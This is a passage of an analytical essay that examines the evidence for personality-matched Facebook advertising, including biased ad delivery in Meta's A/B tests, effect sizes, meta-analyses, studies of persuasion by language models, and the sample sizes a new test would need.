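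However, unequal spending can change who sees an ad. Burtch and colleagues list differing budgets among the reasons Meta's algorithms find different audiences for two ads. The direction of any bias is hard to guess. If the software starts with the likeliest customers, the smaller budget would have reached better prospects, and the mismatched ad should have looked good. If it needs time and money to find those customers, the smaller budget would have reached worse prospects. Since the headline result for installs depends heavily on this small group, it is the least secure of the paper's main findings.

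Similar reach would not have shown whether the matching caused the difference either. The two groups in the beauty campaign's introverted audience were almost equal in size, but ads with similar budgets can reach different kinds of people even when they reach similar numbers.

### Facebook's A/B tests

The reply recommended a newer Facebook tool, the A/B test, as an unbiased way to compare ads. In an A/B test, Meta randomly divides users into groups, each eligible to see only one of the ads. If the other ad wins an auction for someone in that group, the software withholds it and shows the next best ad. This prevents people from seeing several versions.

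Randomly assigning people to ads does not solve the problem of delivery, because the auction still decides whether a person sees the assigned ad. Each ad reaches only part of its group, and the algorithm picks that part to suit the ad, so two groups that start out identical can end up with different viewers.

Braun and Schwartz observed this in tests they ran in the summer of 2018 with the City of Detroit, which wanted to recruit more employees. They tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived within 20 miles of City Hall. Twelve were recruitment ads that differed in the job on offer, the headline and the tone of the text. The other two were public service announcements for local non-profit organisations. Over three weeks, the ads reached 96,150 people.

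Random exposure would have given every ad about the same share of women. Instead, women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for a domestic violence officer, most of which pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer, which had a man in the foreground. The gap between the two public service announcements was wider, at 57.0% against 50.8%. The tone of the text also made a small difference, with women making up 50.3% of the viewers of emotional appeals and 49.2% of the viewers of rational ones. That last comparison is close to the one in a personality study, where researchers rewrite an ad's text for a different temperament.

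These gaps are only a few percentage points, and a researcher could correct for gender. But gender is one of the few characteristics that Facebook reports, and Braun and Schwartz take the gaps as a sign that delivery was also uneven on characteristics that nobody outside the company can check. Their data are not direct evidence about the campaigns of Matz and colleagues, which used other ads and audiences, but they show that the tool recommended in the reply did not guarantee a fair comparison.

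Many researchers have made the same mistake. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, reviewed 133 published studies that used such tools. Most were presented as randomized experiments, and most of their findings were wrongly described as causal. The problem had not become noticeably rarer over time. Some later work is more careful. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026), which tested videos through Meta's ads, acknowledges that Meta apparently did not distribute the ads at random and that the researchers had no control over who saw them.

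### Lift tests and the scale of the problem

Meta also offers Lift tests, which compare people eligible to see an ad with a random control group from whom Meta withholds it. Both groups go through the same auctions. When the ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, the software shows the next best ad instead. The algorithm therefore affects both groups in the same way.

Burtch and colleagues checked how well the two tools balance their groups. They had data that outside researchers lack, including the 72 numbers with which Meta's ad system summarises each user. For each characteristic, they divided the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation. A common rule of thumb treats a result above 0.2 as a meaningful imbalance. They also counted how many differences were statistically significant, which should be about 5% by chance alone.

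| Tests | Number of tests | Significant differences | Differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift tests | 3,204 | 5% | 0.16% |
| All A/B tests | 181,890 | 25% | 22% |
| A/B tests with the same settings for both ads, aimed at conversions | Part of a set of 46,912 | 32% | 14.4% |
| A/B tests with the same settings for both ads, aimed at awareness | 612 | 18% | 5.07% |
| A/B tests with the strictest settings | 3 | About 5% | None |

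The 22% figure overstates the problem for a study like that of Matz and colleagues, because it includes tests in which advertisers deliberately chose different audiences or budgets for the two ads. The 14.4% figure is a closer guide. It comes from tests that used the same audience, budget and bidding method for both ads and asked Meta to find people who would buy or take some other desired step. Campaigns aimed at awareness had less imbalance, since the algorithm tries to show those ads to as many people as possible and selects less for likely buyers. All these tests are from 2025, and Facebook's delivery system may have worked differently when the personality campaigns ran.

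Careful settings can reduce the imbalance further. In the three strictest tests, each ad was a single still image, the two ads had identical settings, and people saw an ad about once on average. A search of two earlier years found 17 more tests of this kind, with similar results. One of the authors also ran a new test with five ads, limited to the Facebook news feed and to one showing per person per week, and again found no sign of imbalance. The authors still warn that no settings can guarantee balance. Their threshold is also loose for outcomes as rare as purchases. In the second invented example above, the groups differ by only 0.18 on the same measure, which is enough to produce the entire 1.54 ratio.

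Three of the five authors are Meta employees who own its stock, and a fourth, Gordon Burtch, works there part-time. The fifth, Brett Gordon, co-wrote the 2018 letter. They do not regard divergent delivery as a fault, because they think an advertiser wants to know how an ad will perform in ordinary use, when the algorithm chooses who sees it. Braun and Schwartz partly agree. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), which summarises their findings for advertisers, recommends that advertisers keep using A/B tests if they only want to predict which ad will do best on the same platform with the same settings.

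That defence does not support a claim about persuasion. In the first invented example, the advertiser could correctly predict that more purchases would continue to follow the matched ad, but still gain no sales from using it, because the frequent buyers would have bought anyway. A Lift test would show zero lift for each ad, since buyers would purchase at the same rate with or without it.

A Lift test on each ad would not fully isolate the effect of matching, though. Braun and Schwartz note that each ad's lift describes only the people the algorithm chose for that ad. A larger lift for the matched ad might come from its content or from viewers who were more open to advertising of any kind. The strict A/B settings deal with this problem better, but they stop the algorithm from targeting likely buyers, so a campaign would probably make fewer sales per person reached. Purchases were already rare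 in the beauty campaign, and a test without this targeting might need to be even larger.

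## How large the effect is

In the beauty campaign, matched ads led to 15.1 purchases per 100,000 people reached, and mismatched ads led to 9.8. The matched rate was 1.54 times the mismatched rate, a large relative difference, but the absolute difference was tiny, at 5.3 purchases per 100,000 people. If matching caused the whole difference, it produced about 84 extra purchases among the 1.58 million people who saw matched ads. This estimate is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 to 7.8 purchases per 100,000.

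The figures below apply the same calculation to all three campaigns, using the counts that Matz and colleagues reported. Rates are conversions per 100,000 people reached. The comparison is with mismatched ads in the first two campaigns and with the company's standard ad in the third.

| Campaign | Matched or tailored ads | Comparison ads | Ratio | Difference | People reached per extra conversion |
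|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 15.1 | 9.8 | 1.54 | 5.3 | 18,800 |
| Crossword app | 661 | 507 | 1.30 | 154 | 650 |
| Bubble-shooter game | 374 | 324 | 1.15 | 50 | 2,000 |

The beauty campaign has the largest ratio and by far the smallest difference, because hardly anyone who saw its ads bought anything. The crossword figure is slightly too high because the low-openness audience, which installed the app more readily, made up 38% of the people who saw matched ads but only 24% of those who saw mismatched ones. With the same mix of audiences in both groups, the difference falls to about 135 per 100,000 and the ratio to 1.27.

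### Before the click and after it

In the beauty campaign, the matched ads' advantage in purchases arose mostly after people clicked. Matched and mismatched ads drew almost the same number of clicks to the shop's website, 5,210 and 5,136. But dividing purchases by clicks instead of reach gives 4.6 purchases per 100 clicks on matched ads and 3.0 per 100 on mismatched ones.

In the app campaigns, more people clicked on the matched or tailored ads, but those who clicked were no more likely to install the app. For the crossword app, 43% of clicks on matched ads led to an install, compared with 46% for mismatched ads, a difference chance could easily explain. For the bubble-shooter game, 51% of clicks on the tailored text led to an install, compared with 58% for the standard text, a difference too large to be chance. The gentler, tailored text seems to have drawn in more people who were merely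 curious.

Matching helped in all three campaigns, but not in the same way. In the first, matched ads raised sales without drawing extra visitors. Their visitors may have been readier to buy, possibly because Facebook showed the matched and mismatched ads to different kinds of people, or the ads may have put visitors in a better mood for buying. The counts can't separate these explanations. In the later campaigns, matched ads worked by catching attention, drawing extra visitors who were no keener to buy than the rest. The later campaigns are therefore weaker replications of the first than the shared direction of their results suggests.

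### What a small effect is worth

Online ads are so cheap that they can pay for themselves even if almost nobody who sees them buys anything. The beauty campaign cost about £3,840, or roughly an eighth of a penny per person reached. Matz and colleagues reported a return on that spending, defined as profits divided by spending, of 409% and 410% for the two matched conditions and 219% and 300% for the mismatched ones. These percentages and the costs imply that each purchase was worth between £31 and £35 to the retailer, so one purchase for every 27,000 or so people reached would have covered the cost of the ads.

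The retailer spent about £1,920 on matched ads and nearly the same on mismatched ones. The matched ads returned about £7,850 and the mismatched ads about £4,970. That gap of nearly £2,900 from one week's advertising is large enough to matter to a marketing manager, even if it looks small per 100,000 people. The figures exclude the designers' fees, but the retailer could spread those fees by showing the same ads to millions more people. The returns also include purchases by women who would have bought anyway, which inflates the figures for both kinds of ad but not necessarily the gap between them.

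Matz and Stillwell had already defended small effects in general in a 2017 paper with Gladstone, *In a World of Big Data, Small Effects Can Still Matter*. Replying to critics of their research on spending and life satisfaction, they argued that a small effect can be valuable if it is reliable. This defence depends on reliability because an advertiser profits from a small advantage only if it recurs in the next campaign.

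The defence also narrows the 2017 abstract's conclusion that psychological targeting can "influence the behavior of large groups of people". The beauty campaign reached a very large group, but by the paper's figures, matching the ads to personality changed the purchases of about 84 people.

### The missing ordinary ad

Byron Sharp, a professor of marketing science at the University of South Australia, doubted that the paper showed even a small advantage. In a 2018 letter to PNAS, he and his colleagues Danenberg and Bellman pointed out that two of its three studies compared matched ads with mismatched ones rather than with untargeted ads, which a real advertiser would otherwise run. They also noted that clicks favoured matching in only two of five comparisons, and suggested that in those two the matched ad might simply have been the better ad.

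Their count is hard to reproduce from the paper's table. The matched or tailored ad had the higher click rate in four of five comparisons. The exception was the introverted audience of the beauty campaign. Among extraverts the difference could be due to chance, so only three cases are clear. The University of South Australia (2018) quotes Sharp as saying of the exception that, "rather inconveniently", the ad with the highest click rate was designed for extraverts but opened by more introverts. He also noted that click rates in the campaign were a little below the industry average for Facebook ads. Both remarks are fair, but they concern clicks, and the paper's main result is about purchases.

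Matz and colleagues replied that the interaction already controls for the quality of each ad. This answers the objection about better ads for the first two campaigns, but not for the bubble-shooter campaign, which had no interaction to test.

The reply also doesn't include a comparison with an ordinary ad. An interaction measures only the gap between matched and mismatched ads. If the retailer had also run an ordinary ad, the reported interaction would be the same whether that ad led to 10 or 15 purchases per 100,000. At 10, nearly the whole gap would be a benefit of matching. At 15, the matched ads would have gained nothing, and the gap would show only that the wrong ad puts people off.

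Later experiments suggest that, at least in politics, much of the gap between matched and mismatched ads arises because mismatched ads put people off. In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) showed each of 1,101 Americans one of three ads for a fictional organisation that worked to reduce crime and improve relations with the police. One ad appealed to liberal values, one to conservative values and one to neither. Based on their regression results, a strongly conservative person's attitude to the organisation was about 0.35 standard deviations more favourable after the conservative ad than after the neutral one, but about 0.77 less favourable after the liberal ad. A strongly liberal person's attitude was about 0.23 more favourable after the liberal ad than after the neutral one, but about 1.33 less favourable after the conservative ad.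 People in the middle liked the neutral ad best.

Those ads stated their politics openly, and an introvert who sees a picture of a party is unlikely to feel attacked in the same way. Harm may therefore have made up a much smaller share of the effect in the beauty campaign. But the experiment shows that Sharp's objection has merit, and that an advertiser who can't match ads to people accurately might do better with a neutral ad.

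The bubble-shooter campaign comes closest to the comparison that Sharp wanted, and its ratio of 1.15 is the lowest of the three. But student judges found its ordinary ad clearly more extraverted than the tailored one, so even this ad was somewhat mismatched to the audience rather than neutral.

### A meta-analysis that finds almost nothing

In *The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, published in *Psychology & Marketing* in October 2025, Perla, Maran and colleagues pooled the results of 41 studies from marketing, psychology and computer science. It was the first meta-analysis to cover both steps of psychological targeting, inferring people's personalities and tailoring messages to them. They found that digital traces predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, and that personality-tailored messages have negligible effects on behaviour.

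Predictions that explain 5% of the variance in personality have a correlation of about 0.22 with measured personality. An advertiser using them to guess whether someone is above or below average on a trait would be right about 57% of the time. This is far less impressive than earlier reports that computers judge people better than their friends do, but it is close to the 58% implied for the beauty campaign's introverted audience.

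The two weaknesses compound each other. If the benefit of a matched message rises in proportion to the trait, an advertiser working from such predictions gets only about 22% of the benefit that perfect knowledge would bring. When the tailored message has little effect to begin with, 22% of that effect is almost nothing. Perla and colleagues conclude that the combined effect "approaches zero" once they control for flaws in design and evaluation. They also found that a study's rigour, more than its type of model or data, determined how accurate its predictions appeared, which suggests that some of the field's better results come from weaker methods.

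The meta-analysis is serious evidence against large claims for psychological targeting, but it conflicts with the beauty campaign's result less than it seems to. The correlation between seeing a matched ad and buying something in that campaign was about 0.002, which looks negligible but is based on the same purchases as the ratio of 1.54. Another standard conversion, which starts from the odds ratio, gives a correlation of about 0.12. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether a study of rare purchases counts as evidence for a small effect or for no effect.

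The 2017 study also used a different method from the targeting that Perla and colleagues define, in which machine learning predicts each consumer's personality. Matz and colleagues chose audiences by a single Like and measured the combined effect of inferring personality and matching ads to it. Weak predictions would already have reduced the differences they found, so those differences shouldn't be discounted again for low accuracy. The concern about flawed designs does apply, because Facebook did not assign the ads at random.

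Matz (2026) lists no reply to the meta-analysis among the peer-reviewed papers on her CV, but the citation counts there are older than the meta-analysis, so the list may be out of date.

### The evidence that matching persuades

Other reviews are more favourable, partly because they address broader questions. The 2022 meta-analysis *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, by Joyal-Desmarais and a larger team, covered 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motivations. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues cite it in their 2025 article as evidence that matching works especially well when it appeals to people's goals, values or identities. A copywriter can make a specific offer to someone who wants a better job, but can use an extraversion score only as a hint about tone. According to the 2025 article, studies commonly fail to separate the benefit of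 matching from the harm of mismatching, which limits what an advertiser can learn from their average result.

Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, reviewed 53 experiments on personalised ads of many kinds. Randhawa's report on the results for marketers, *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*, describes the ads as slightly more effective and adds that the 114 effects showed no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results over others. The effects also did not vary with age or gender.

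Neither review is specifically about personality. Experiments with language models come closer to the 2017 study, because a model can rewrite one message for many personalities at almost no cost. In 2024 the results conflicted. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues ran seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total and found that personalised messages written by ChatGPT had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones. Simchon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about personality-matched political ads in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. But Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that political messages GPT-4 tailored to what it had been told about each reader were no more persuasive than its untailored messages. Teeny and Matz replied that researchers should ask when such personalisation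 helps rather than whether it does.

Hackenburg and Margetts gave the model demographic and political details, not personality scores, so their result doesn't refute a claim about personality. It does show that knowing more about a reader doesn't necessarily make a message more persuasive. A good general argument may already persuade nearly everyone it could persuade.

The disagreement continued into 2025. In January Carrella and colleagues, who tested warnings about targeted political ads, called the persuasive benefits of microtargeting "well-established". The 2025 paper *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* studied debates rather than single messages, so the model could respond to what its opponent had just written. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had some personal details about the opponent. The paper also acknowledges the main theoretical doubt about microtargeting,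 which works only if different groups respond differently to the same message. Some researchers dispute that they do, at least to a useful degree.

### From ratings to purchases

Most of the favourable experiments measure how persuasive people find a message, or what they think or intend after reading it. Perla and colleagues found negligible effects on behaviour. Both results can be right, because a matched ad can shift everyone's rating by half a point but changes a purchase only for someone who was already close to buying.

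A simple model shows how the two kinds of result might fit together, with a small shift in people's inclination to buy producing a large relative increase in purchases. Suppose that this inclination follows a normal curve and that only people above a very high threshold buy. If 9.8 people in 100,000 are above it, raising everyone's inclination by 0.11 standard deviations puts 15.1 above it. A shift that most psychologists would call small would then raise sales by about half. The model may be wrong about how shoppers behave, and people who rate an ad more highly may be no more inclined to buy.

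Researchers often settle for ratings instead of measuring purchases because ratings require far fewer participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.11 standard deviations on a rating scale, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 1,300 people per group. Detecting the same shift through purchases takes several hundred times as many.

### How many people a new test would need

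For two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number of people in each is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two purchase rates, and 7.85 is the constant for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) at the 5% significance level. With the beauty campaign's rates of 15.1 and 9.8 per 100,000, the formula gives about 700,000 people per group. The original campaign had more than twice that many per group, so it was large enough to detect an effect of the reported size.

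The true effect may well be smaller. If matched ads sell 1.15 times as much, the ratio in the bubble-shooter campaign, a new test would need about 7.7 million people per group. The required number grows quickly as the effect shrinks because it is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the two groups' purchase rates. A campaign the size of the original would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting such an effect. Whenever it did, the measured effect would be too large, because at that size a ratio must reach about 1.24 to be statistically significant.

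The main obstacle would be the size of the audience. Reaching 15 million people would cost less than £20,000 at the beauty campaign's prices, but the UK has fewer than 15 million women aged 18 to 40. The researchers would have to widen the audience, run the test in several countries or choose a more common outcome. A test that measured app installs would need far fewer people. At the crossword campaign's install rates, about 38,000 people per group would be enough to detect the difference seen in that campaign, and about 150,000 to detect a ratio of 1.15.
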